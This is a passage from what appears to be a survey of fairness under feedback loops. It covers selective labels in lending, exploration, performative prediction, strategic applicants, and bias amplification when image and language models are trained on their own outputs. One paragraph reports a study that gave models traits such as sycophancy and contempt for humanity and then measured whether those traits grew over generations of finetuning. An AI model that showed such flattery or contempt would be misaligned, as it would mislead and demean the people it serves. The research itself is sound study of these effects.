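*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024), by Vijay Keswani, Anay Mehrotra and Elisa Celis, presents a family of exploration strategies for different settings. These strategies guarantee that the lender explores every subpopulation, that the share of false positives stays below a limit, and that the trained classifier converges to the desired one. In tests on real data, exploration raised true positive rates for all groups with a small loss of predictive performance.

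A lender can explore less over time. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied how to balance the value of observing new outcomes against the cost. The best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as the lender learns from those outcomes.

### The objection to experimenting on people

Exploration exposes people to harm so that the decision-maker can learn. A borrower who defaults on a test loan gets a worse credit record, and a released defendant may hurt someone else. Kilbertus and colleagues call fully random decisions unacceptable or unethical in practice, since courts would have to release defendants by a coin flip. For lending, they suggest accepting everyone the model expects to repay and randomising only among the rest, so that no promising applicant is rejected by chance. They also note that exploration doesn't have to be random,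 since a lender could accept every nth applicant.

A lottery gives similar applicants the same chance of acceptance, which is what individual fairness requires, though people may also object that two such applicants can get different answers. The current rule does worse by this standard, because it always refuses middling applicants from one group and always accepts them from the other.

Refusing to explore also harms applicants. Every year, the lender in the example refuses 48 members of the disadvantaged group who would have repaid, including 24 middling applicants whom h\* would accept, and nobody finds out. This is a good argument for small test loans, where the lender can absorb much of the loss. The argument is weaker for bail, where a mistake can injure a third party. Yang and colleagues warn that their method applies fairness constraints to ordinary decisions but not to exploration,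 so one group could receive more of the opportunities or more of the failed loans that result from exploration.

### Retraining without exploration

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that keeps a fixed cut-off and retrains its model only on data from accepted people. Their benchmark is a stable point, a model that is already optimal for the data its own use produces. They prove that retraining once on accepted people can produce a model as far from the one retrained on everyone's data as the set of available models allows, even if applicants never respond to the lender's decisions.

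In a lending version of their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but 90 percent have a feature value of −1 and 10 percent have +1. The model multiplies this value by a number θ between 0 and B and accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which accepts all applicants. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with +1 and sees only their repayments. Retraining then moves θ to B, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90 percent, who would also have repaid.

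Their remedy is to assume a range for each refused person's chance of repaying and train against the worst case in that range. The lender derives the range from similar accepted people, given a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change with the features. For example, if strong applicants repay 90 percent of the time and repayment rates differ by at most 30 points between neighbouring grades, middling applicants must repay between 60 and 100 percent of the time. With a limit of 45 points, the range would start at 45 percent, and the lender couldn't tell whether middling applicants were worth accepting.

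If retraining on everyone's outcomes would converge, robust retraining ends up within a bounded distance of the stable point. The bound shrinks when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower ranges. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, robust retraining came closer to the stable point than any other method tested without full labels, and its loss nearly matched that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Pooling accepted people's data from three rounds barely improved on using one round. The simulation used demographic parity, which the lender can measure without knowing who would repay, so it doesn't address the hidden equal opportunity gap.

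The lender also has to know how quickly repayment rates can change. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender can't learn this from accepted people's records alone, because two populations could behave identically above the cut-off and differently below it. They suggest asking experts or accepting some applicants at random. Their estimate of the limit on this change, based on 2,000 random acceptances, was almost twice the true value. Using this estimate left the final model further from the stable point but raised its loss by only 0.001.

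## What if people change in response to the decisions?

A loan can change the borrower's credit score, so the lender's decisions this year affect who qualifies next year. Even with complete and accurate records, a lender could choose the best policy for this year's applicants and leave some of them worse off when they apply again.

### How far acceptance rises

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* modelled one round of this process. In its tests, a repaid loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, a default subtracted 150, and a refusal left it unchanged. A borrower who repays with probability p therefore gains 75p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A loan from the three-grade lender raises a strong applicant's score by 52.5 points on average, but lowers a middling applicant's by 15 and a weak applicant's by 82.5.

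The table applies these figures to the 200 members of the disadvantaged group.

| Acceptance rate | Who gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody | 0 |
| 40% | Strong applicants | +21 |
| 60% | Strong and middling applicants | +18 |
| 82% | The same, plus 44 weak applicants | About 0 |
| 100% | Everyone | −15 |

Suppose the group's records are so badly damaged that a lender training for accuracy refuses all 200 members. A fairness constraint that raises acceptance to 40 or 60 percent helps the group. At 82 percent, the group's average score ends up where it started, and at higher rates it ends up lower. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, can push acceptance that far when the other group is better qualified. If the lender accepts 90 percent of both groups, the disadvantaged group's average score falls by about 7 points. The lender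 is more likely to accept this many when the disadvantaged group is small, because it then loses less by accepting too many of that group's members than by refusing good customers in the larger group.

Recovering h\* can also leave the group with a lower average score than training for accuracy alone would. If the one-in-three fault affects the records once, a lender training for accuracy accepts only the strong applicants, and the average rises by 21 points. Under equal opportunity, the lender also accepts the middling applicants, and the average rises by only 18 points. *Delayed Impact* calls a smaller improvement than the unconstrained policy would have produced "relative harm", and an actual decline "active harm".

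The relative harm occurs because this lender accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, while a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if that chance is above 67 percent. *Delayed Impact* assumes that banks are more cautious and lend only above that level. For example, if a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment. A bank that maximises profit under this assumption never lowers a group's average score, but a fairness constraint can still make it do so.

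In the paper's simulation with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers at the four-to-one ratio, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. At ten to one, neither constraint caused a decline. The paper also shows that equal opportunity can cause harm in cases where demographic parity brings improvement, so equal opportunity isn't always the safer choice.

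Biased records strengthen the case for a fairness constraint. If a bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, so it can raise the group's acceptance rate further before the loans start to do harm.

The model may understate the damage done by refusals. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which rejected applicants apply elsewhere, and the resulting credit checks lower their scores. A lender that satisfies demographic parity when it launches its model may therefore become unfair later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training the most accurate model that keeps a chosen measure of delayed harm at or below zero. To do this, the lender would need data on what happened to people after earlier decisions.

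### When a badly served group leaves

Researchers soon began to study many rounds of decisions instead of one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues ran simulations for *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Valdrighi and colleagues cite it among the studies showing that decisions that are fair in every round may not be fair over the whole period. For example, suppose a lender accepts 90 percent of each group's repayers in a good year and 60 percent in a bad one. If one group has 100 repayers in the good year and 50 in the bad year, its true positive rate over both years is 80 percent. If the other group has 50 in the good year and 100 in the bad year, its rate is 70 percent.

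People can also stop applying. Xueru Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Group Retention When Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes their model, in which a group's expected size next year depends on its present size, the share who stay and the number of new arrivals. For example, if 100 people from each of two groups join a service every year, a group that keeps 80 percent of its members each year settles at 500 people, and one that keeps 60 percent settles at 250. The smaller group then contributes less training data, so the classifier may serve it worse and drive more of its members away.

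*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one group disappears. A model makes a single prediction for everyone, but the right value is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Group A starts with 70 percent of the users. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.7, so group B gets the larger error and some of its members leave. Each retraining moves the groups' shares a fifth further from 50 percent. Group B's share falls from 30 percent to 26, 21, 15, 9 and 0.2, and reaches zero in the sixth round.

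The model then makes no errors, because everyone it would have served badly has left. If the groups had started at exactly the same size, neither would have shrunk, but the average squared error would have stayed at 0.25. An operator that judged the two results by their error would prefer the one in which group B has left.

In the repeated-bias model, a shrinking group made recovery easier because its wrong records lost influence. Here the people themselves leave. Those who remain may differ from those who left, so a rule that is right for the remaining members could be wrong for the original group.

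Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2018 with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst mix of groups within some distance of the observed one. Jin and colleagues note that this improved fairness but did not guarantee that retraining would converge. In one of their examples, the method favours whichever group is currently served worse. That group grows, the other becomes the worse-served one, and the model alternates between two values forever.

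### Retraining until the model stops changing

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A distribution map D(θ) describes the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable, or a stable point, if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges customers more interest if it predicts they are high-risk, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a lender predicts a single repayment rate θ for a whole group, and the group's actual rate is then 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the lender first predicts 40 percent, 50 percent of the group repays. Retraining raises the prediction to 50 percent, then to 55 and 57.5, and it approaches 60. At 60 percent, the prediction matches the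 actual rate, so retraining no longer changes it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

These symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity, a limit on how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature that the loss function (the measure of error in training) has anywhere, and the loss is then called γ-strongly convex.
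- β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and the loss is then called β-smooth. (This β has nothing to do with the survival probabilities of records.)

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the lending example, ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If the actual rate rose by 1.2 points for every point of the prediction, any distance would grow by a fifth per round.

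Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. Neither is necessarily good for the people concerned. Suppose the group's actual repayment rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted rate. The stable prediction is 20 percent, with an average squared error of 0.16. Predicting that nobody will repay lowers the actual rate to 10 percent and the error to 0.10. This prediction is optimal because repayment is easier to predict when nearly everyone defaults.

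### Stable and still wrong

Convergence doesn't remove bias from the records. If the lender's file again lists one in three repaid loans as a default, the group whose repayment rate is 0.3 + 0.5θ has a recorded rate of 0.2 + θ/3, and retraining settles at a prediction of 30 percent. That prediction matches the file exactly, but 45 percent of the group actually repay. With accurate records, both the prediction and the repayment rate would have been 60 percent. Half of the 30-point gap between the two predictions is an error in the records, and the other half is real harm from the higher interest. If the lender corrected its records, it would first see a repayment rate of 45 percent, and the rate would return to 60 percent only after several more rounds of retraining.

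A stable point can also treat groups unequally even when every record is correct. In another example from Jin and colleagues, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified. Applicants in the larger group, which makes up 70 percent of the total, can raise their apparent scores by 20 percent of the cut-off, while those in the smaller group can raise theirs by 1 percent. Retraining for accuracy raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625, where it stays. The model then classifies everyone in the larger group correctly, but only 88 percent of the smaller group. Its only errors are rejections of qualified people, and the true positive rate is 100 percent in the larger group and 76 percent in the smaller.

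Adding a fairness penalty in each round may prevent retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues show that a common penalty, on the variance of the groups' losses, can make the training objective non-convex, so the usual guarantee no longer applies. They propose instead to add the average of the groups' squared losses, weighted by group size and multiplied by a strength ρ. This gives more influence to a group with a high loss while keeping the objective convex. Retraining with this penalty converges to a unique stable point if

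ε(1 + (2ρL + 1)β/γ) < 1,

where L is the largest possible loss. A stronger penalty therefore requires data that respond less to the model. Even with ρ = 0 the condition is stricter than Perdomo's, because it allows each round's population to depend on the previous one as well as on the model.

Jin and colleagues consider two groups whose members stay or leave depending on how well the model serves them. They prove that a stronger penalty never widens the gap between the groups' losses at the stable point, assuming that the larger group always has the lower loss and that a wider gap in losses leads to a wider gap in participation. In experiments on synthetic data, credit records and images of digits, the penalty reduced unfairness, but all three experiments simulated how people responded.

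Outside these conditions, the penalty may only delay the damage. In the example where group B disappears, even an extremely strong penalty leaves the prediction above 0.5, so group B still shrinks, though it loses 1.4 percentage points in the first round instead of 4.

### Retraining under strong feedback

Many real decisions violate the sensitivity condition because they depend on a cut-off. Suppose a school gives extra teaching to students whose predicted chance of graduating is at most 50 percent. In an extreme case, everyone who gets the extra teaching graduates and nobody else does. If the model predicts a 0 percent chance for every student, they all get the teaching and graduate. Retraining on that year's results raises the prediction to 100 percent, so nobody gets the teaching and nobody graduates. The predictions alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever, and no single stable model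 exists.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) solves this problem with two changes to the retraining. The school trains on the results of all past years instead of only the last, and when it stops retraining, it picks one of its past models at random for each prediction. If the first prediction is 0, training on all past results gives later predictions of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2.

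Their theorem makes no assumption about how people respond. It requires a γ-strongly convex loss whose slope never exceeds some limit G. After T rounds with one observed outcome each, the random mixture's expected loss is at most

G²(ln T + 1)/(2γT)

above that of the best single model on the data that the mixture produces. For squared error and predictions between 0 and 1, this limit is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. Earlier guarantees for retraining with limited data needed a number of records that grew exponentially with the number of model parameters.

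The mixture is stable in the sense that the school has no reason to retrain, but the theorem doesn't concern fairness. Two similar students may get different predictions because the school happened to draw different models for them. The method also doesn't correct wrong records, so the lender whose file lists a third of repaid loans as defaults would still end up predicting 30 percent.

Strong feedback does not always drown out real differences between people. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that depend partly on the model's predictions and partly on a stable signal, such as an item's quality, which the model can't affect. Suppose the average outcome is 0.1 times the quality plus twice the prediction. Ordinary retraining would roughly double the predictions every round. The remedy is regularisation, here a penalty on large predictions, which is δ times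 their square. With δ = 3, each new prediction is

(0.1 × quality + 2 × old prediction)/4.

Suppose a strong applicant has quality +1, a weak one has quality −1, and the first model predicts the reverse. With successive retrainings, the strong applicant's prediction goes from −1 to −0.48, −0.21, −0.08, −0.02 and +0.02, and then approaches +0.05. The weak applicant's predictions are the same with opposite signs, so the model first ranks the strong applicant above the weak one after the fifth retraining. In general, this method can control positive feedback of any strength, provided 1 + δ is greater than that strength.

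Retraining recovers the ranking but not the scale, since 0.05 is far from the applicant's true quality of 1. The ranking would be enough for a website that only orders its videos, but a lender also needs a cut-off. Hardt shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models and then restore the scale, but this requires unlimited data. It also requires outcomes for every kind of applicant, which a lender doesn't have if it refuses some kinds entirely.

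Whether retraining corrects bias depends largely on what the stable signal contains. If the file misrecords one group's repayments at the same rate every year, this error, like the rest of the signal, doesn't depend on the model, so retraining preserves it. The model may then rank applicants correctly within the group but wrongly against applicants from other groups. Unequal feedback can also distort the comparison between groups. With δ = 3, applicants whose outcomes respond to predictions with strength 2 end up with predictions twice as high as equally good applicants whose outcomes don't respond.

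### Fairness measures that fail on deployment

A model may stop satisfying a fairness measure as soon as people act on its predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) illustrate this in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* with a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30 percent chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81 percent chance with one. Lenders initially approve 30 percent of them, so about 45 percent become homeowners. A model that predicts "no" for every low-income applicant is therefore right 55 percent of the time, whichever group the applicant belongs to. This satisfies equality of predictive values, which requires each kind of prediction to be equally reliable in both groups.

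Suppose loan officers respond by approving 60 percent of the low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 61 percent of all low-income applicants in that group become homeowners, so the prediction "no" is right only 39 percent of the time. In the other group it is still right 55 percent of the time. The model has become less fair by this measure because more people in the poorer group own homes.

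Equal opportunity can fail for the same reason, because a change in outcomes changes who counts as a positive case. Demographic parity does not have this problem, because it compares predictions without using outcomes.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measures based on counterfactual outcomes, which describe what would happen to a person under a particular decision. The lender's label, "would repay if accepted", is one such outcome. Accepting more people doesn't change it, so equal opportunity defined with this label holds before and after deployment. But their analysis assumes that the people themselves stay the same. If a loan changes a borrower's chance of repaying the next one, the counterfactual outcomes change too.

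### When a fairer policy also costs the lender less

Fairness constraints usually appear to cost the lender something because the lender compares policies on its existing applicants. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* asks whether this cost persists after the policies have changed the population. Valdrighi and colleagues use a weight λ between 0 and 1 to set how much a policy values fairness relative to the lender's costs. For each λ, they find the best policy for the original applicants, update everyone's score based on its decisions, and apply the same policy again. One policy dominates another if, on the updated applicants, it is at least as good for both fairness and the lender, and better for at least one of them.

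Their theorem concerns applicants on whom the lender expects to break even. Suppose accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender next time than refusing them would. If fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, every policy with a small enough λ is then dominated by a fairer one. If the measure of harm counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, the theorem also requires that a refusal lower a person's score no more than a default does.

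Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs 5, so the lender breaks even on people with a five-in-six chance of repaying. If repaying raises such a person's chance of repaying the next loan to 90 percent, the lender can expect to earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 units on that loan. Five in six of the first loans are repaid, so each first loan adds about 0.33 units of expected earnings in the next round, while a refusal adds nothing. The lender therefore also gains by accepting people slightly below the break-even point.

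If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also reduce acceptance in the advantaged group. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then outweigh that loss, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theorem on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the FICO credit-score data, 88 percent of them White and 12 percent Black. They used the same costs, with a default lowering an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowering it by 50. Without a fairness weight, the lender's cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The table shows the results when fairness was defined as improving the worse-off group's position.

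| Points gained by repaying | Weights dominated by a fairer policy | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for White applicants didn't change. When fairness meant closing the gap instead, that cut-off rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The lost business outweighed the gains from Black applicants, and the lender did best with no fairness weight.

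These comparisons count only the lender's costs after the scores have changed, so they leave out losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are small near the break-even point but could be substantial at a cut-off of 550. The analysis also stops after one update, and the researchers leave repeated rounds for future work.

The lender can also gain from harm to borrowers, since it makes fewer errors when applicants have become less qualified. In an extreme test, defaults lowered scores by 150 points, while repayments and refusals left them unchanged. Small increases in the fairness weight then made the lender more accurate while Black applicants' chances of repaying fell. When the researchers counted only profits and losses on loans the lender made, the same policies brought it no gain.

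## What if a model's outputs become the next model's training data?

A lender that doesn't know whether some applicants would have repaid can use its current model to fill in the missing labels, then train next year's model on the result. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on web text that earlier models wrote. In both cases, a model's mistakes become part of the next model's training data, even if no applicant changes and no outside process damages the records.

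### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a model trained on true labels mislabels 2 percent of a large group and 5 percent of a small group, for which it has fewer records. It then labels a new batch, which is used to train a second model, and so on. Assume that each model reproduces the mistakes in its training labels and adds new ones at the same rates. A new mistake sometimes undoes an old one, so after t generations the share of correct labels is (1 + (1 − 2e)^t)/2, where e is the first model's error rate for the group.

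| Generation | Large group correct | Small group correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 91% | 80% | 11 |
| 10 | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| 20 | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| 40 | 60% | 51% | 9 |

The small group loses accuracy first. The gap later narrows, but only because the large group's labels are also approaching a coin flip.

Chance also affects small groups more. Suppose a model labels each applicant by a random draw that matches the repayment rate in its training data. The rate will drift slightly with every batch, and if one batch contains no repayments, no later batch will contain any. For a repayment rate p, the variety in the labels, p(1 − p), shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per generation in batches of n people. After 40 generations, a group with 40 people per batch keeps on average 36 percent of its original variety, and a group with 160 keeps 78 percent. Researchers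 call the general process model collapse, in which models trained on their own outputs first lose the rare cases and eventually produce nearly the same thing every time.

### Why a fairness constraint may not notice

After its one-in-three fault, the three-grade lender has a model that accepts only the strong applicants of the disadvantaged group. Suppose this model now labels new applicants, marking those it would accept as repaying and the rest as defaulting. On the resulting file, the model makes no errors and has a true positive rate of 100 percent in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. h\* also satisfies equal opportunity, but it makes 40 errors by accepting the disadvantaged group's middling applicants. Training under the equal opportunity constraint therefore keeps the current model. If the lender had imposed the constraint a year earlier, while the file still held recorded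 outcomes, it would have recovered h\*, and later models would have copied h\*.

The lender can avoid this by drawing each label at random from the estimated repayment chance. A middling applicant from the disadvantaged group then gets a positive label 40 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the new file has the same repayment rates as the old one, so equal opportunity still recovers h\*. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found more generally that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

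### Forty generations of image models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built such chains with image models. In the first kind of chain, a fixed generator supplied the images, and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. In the second kind, the generators formed a chain as well, each trained on images from the one before. The experiments used four datasets:

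- MNIST and SVHN contain images of digits, which the classifier sorts into low and high. The researchers coloured the images green or red to create two groups, and made 70 percent of the favoured class green.
- CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether annotators called a face attractive, and the groups are men and women.
- FairFace contains 108,501 faces. The classifier predicts gender, and the groups are seven racial categories and two age bands.

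The digit chains ran for 40 generations and the face chains for 5 to 10.

| Dataset | Chain of classifiers | Chain of generators and classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy falls 10–15% | Images useless for training by generation 15 |
| SVHN | Accuracy falls 10–15%, fairness gaps grow by about 20 points | Useless by generation 5 |
| CelebA | Close to chance from the start | Useless between generations 1 and 5, men eventually vanish |
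| FairFace | From 57% to chance within 10 generations | Useless between generations 1 and 5, group balance survives |

The digit results are better evidence of gradual decline than the CelebA results. On CelebA, the first generator misrepresented the photographs, so the classifiers failed before errors could accumulate.

The original majority didn't always take over. Men made up 42 percent of the original CelebA photographs and 0 percent of the generated images by the end. But those final images of women mostly counted as unattractive, although most of the original photographs were labelled attractive. The MNIST images converged on something like an 8, which put about 80 percent of them in the favoured class, while the two colours stayed balanced.

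Checking each classifier against its predecessor's labels would not have revealed the decline, because accuracy on those labels was nearly 100 percent and the equalized odds gap was about zero, as with the lender's relabelled file.

### Rebalancing the training batches

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy called STAR, which is designed to give every combination of group and label an equal share of each training batch. It draws 25 to 33 percent more samples than the batch needs, fills each combination's quota as far as possible, and fills any remaining places with random samples. This resembles reweighing, except that in later generations the previous model supplies the labels. STAR can therefore give a group more examples without correcting any wrong labels.

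In the classifier chains, STAR reduced the gaps in acceptance and error rates on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. It also improved accuracy on MNIST. After generation 15 on MNIST, the error-rate gap began to widen again while the acceptance gap kept narrowing. STAR didn't help on FairFace, because the generator produced almost no usable faces for six of the seven racial categories.

When each generator was also trained on the previous generator's outputs, rebalancing the generators' data preserved the mix of groups and labels better than rebalancing the classifiers' data. But it reduced accuracy on MNIST and CelebA, and it may expose the few minority examples to more rounds of copying. On MNIST, rebalancing the classifiers' data preserved the mix better when half of the generators' training data was real. In that test, the classifier's predictions determined the mix of real images, so rebalancing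 the classifier's data also helped preserve the mix in the real half.

### When applicants adapt to the model

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) describes applicants who look at last year's model and improve their features if acceptance is worth the effort. The improvement is real, so they become more likely to be qualified. Each new training set contains all the old records, plus a small batch labelled by people and a much larger batch labelled by the latest model.

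In an example from the paper, a training set has four records, two of them positive. Four applicants adapt until the model accepts them all, and it labels all four positive, although only three are qualified. People label two more records, one of them positive. Adding these six records raises the positive share of the training set from 50 to 70 percent, so the next model is more lenient.

Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every round, and that it approaches 100 percent if human labels are scarce enough. The share of applicants who are qualified rises when applicants first adapt. Under certain conditions on how features are distributed, this share then falls each round because people have less reason to improve when the model is lenient, but it never drops below its starting level.

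Drawing labels at random from the estimated probabilities stabilises both rates but preserves any bias in the human labels. If human labellers underrate one of two identical groups, the gap in acceptance rates lasts indefinitely with random labels, and until the model accepts everybody with ordinary model labels. Using ordinary labels only for the underrated group closes the gap and then reverses it, so Xie and Zhang suggest that the decision-maker stop retraining when the gap is smallest, which was round 5 in one simulation.

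Xie and Zhang also examine demographic parity imposed in every round. This makes acceptance rates equal, but the underlying disparity can persist. For example, if the constraint lowers a group's cut-off from 60 points to 50, an applicant with 45 has a reason to reach 50 but not 60. When people know the cut-off accurately enough, the group would still have the lower acceptance rate if the constraint were removed in the next round. Xie and Zhang conclude that the constraint may not benefit the group in the long run, since without it the group can sometimes overtake the other. But they prove only that this happens in some populations, and equal acceptance rates in the meantime have some value to applicants.

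### Language models trained on their own text

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then ran chains of five generations, training on biographies written by the model. In some chains they continued training the previous model, and in others they restarted from an earlier one. The model wrote the biographies either by continuing the openings of real ones or by writing new ones after seeing three examples.

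The table shows the results after five generations. The gap score combines the differences between men's and women's true positive rates across professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Chain | Gap score | Accuracy on professions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any model-written text | 13.2 | 80% | 42% |
| Continued, completed biographies | 19.4 | 77% | 32% |
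| Continued, new biographies | 13.5 | 72% | 25% |
| Restarted, completed biographies | 17.9 | 78% | 39% |
| Restarted, new biographies | 18.9 | 82% | 37% |

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. In the first generation, the gap score rose to between 15.8 and 17.5 in all four chains while MMLU fell by less than 2 points, which supports their claim. The later results are less consistent. In the second chain, the gap score peaked at 18.8, then returned almost to its starting level as the model lost its ability to answer questions. They also note that the models became better at predicting text, but they measured this on the model-written training data, which may simply have become more predictable.

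Continued training can itself increase bias. Training on the human biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2. To separate this effect from that of training on model outputs, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trains a second chain of models on the same amount of fresh real text in every generation.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on generated text with training on real text. The models continued news articles, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned right. The researchers also reduced the disadvantaged side's share of the prompts from 40 to 22 percent over three generations, to imitate users who leave. When they kept training the same Llama 3.1-8B model across generations, the share of right-leaning continuations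 rose from 56 to 71 percent with generated text and to 60 percent with real text. When they restarted from the base model each time, the final shares were 65 and 61 percent, respectively.

The same researchers found that the accuracy gap between easy and hard mathematics problems shrank over the generations as overall accuracy fell. This also happens in the later generations of the two-group example, so a smaller gap does not mean the model is recovering.

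Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found much less amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave each initial model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, then trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth generation or later. This happened in only 12 of 270 runs with generated documents. In chat training, amplification was rare and easily disrupted. In one case, using 26 initial examples instead of 24 made the trait decay instead. With more data, traits typically persisted for up to 20 generations without growing.

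Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its recent answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. Wang, Cai and colleagues also used preference training, but they chose the preferred answers by writing quality, and political bias didn't increase. This suggests that how the preferred answers are chosen matters more than preference training itself. Roe and colleagues studied personality traits, though, so their results don't rule out growing gaps between social groups.

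### How much independent data is enough?

None of these studies found a share of independent data that reliably stops amplification. The table shows what each one tried.

| Study | Independent data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wyllie and colleagues | Half of the training data | Slower decline |
| Wyllie and colleagues, MNIST generators | 10 to 100% of the images | Less decline with more real images, but some even at 100% |
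| Xie and Zhang | 1 human label per 20 model labels in each round | Acceptance approaches 100% |
| Proskurina and colleagues, completed biographies | About 48% of the text | Gap score rises |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, news | Original data kept, a quarter of the total by generation 3 | Slower growth in bias |
| Roe and colleagues | None | Usually no amplification |

Wyllie and colleagues' models got worse even when all the images were real, because each classifier still took its labels from the previous one. Using new inputs therefore doesn't remove the need for new labels. Text from a different model isn't independent either. When Wang, Cai and colleagues took half of the training text from another language model, the share of right-leaning continuations still rose from 62 to 72 percent.

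The evidence on keeping old data has changed. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 repeatedly on political news it had generated. According to Wang, Cai and colleagues, the 2024 version of that study found that accumulating data moved the bias back towards neutral, but they couldn't reproduce this result. Holistic AI's summary of *Bias Amplification* now reports that none of the three strategies tested, including accumulation, stopped the bias from growing. The effect of accumulation also depends on the task. In a test of preferences for non-creative writing, Wang, Cai and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as real data.

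Their own remedy for news generates several candidate texts per prompt and selects the best, taking more from the disadvantaged side. It reduced bias more than accumulation did. But one of its selection rules compares each candidate with the real article, so the method also depends on independent data.

The two-group example shows why adding true labels can slow the damage without ending it. If a share m of each generation's labels is true, the share of correct labels settles at

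1/2 + (1 − 2e)m / (2(1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − m))).

The table gives the results after 40 generations. In the last row, each model trains on the original true labels and equal-sized batches from every earlier model.

| Training labels | Large group correct | Small group correct |
|---|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 60% | 51% |
| 10% true | 85% | 74% |
| 50% true | 96% | 91% |
| Original and all later labels kept | 92% | 82% |

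Even at 50 percent, the gap is 5 points instead of the original 3. Keeping all the data slows the decline, but the true labels become a smaller share of the total each time.

Taori and Hashimoto's condition fits several results. Random labels stabilise Xie and Zhang's chains, and the traits in Roe and colleagues' study mostly persist without growing, as they would if the models reproduced their training data faithfully. We can't tell from the condition in advance which language models will be faithful enough. Sharma and Deshpande's theory doesn't apply, because a model's labels depend on a person's features as well as on group and outcome.

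The three-grade lender has a clearer threshold. Suppose it mixes its model's labels with accurate outcomes from a random sample of applicants, which it would need test loans to obtain. The model labels the disadvantaged group's middling applicants as defaulting, but 60 percent of them repay. A lender training for accuracy alone will accept these applicants only if at least five in six labels are real outcomes.

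Equal opportunity needs fewer real labels. If half of the labels are real, h\* has measured true positive rates of 88 percent in the disadvantaged group and 90 percent in the other, so it narrowly fails the constraint. The most accurate fair classifier still accepts all 40 middling applicants in the disadvantaged group. It equalises the rates by rejecting about 12 of the 160 middling applicants in the other group.

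## What evidence is there of feedback loops in systems in use, and what does the law require?

Studies of feedback loops differ in how much of the loop they observe, from a model's prediction to the decision, the new records and the next model:

- A simulation on real records starts from data that an organisation collected and calculates how a model would have changed them.
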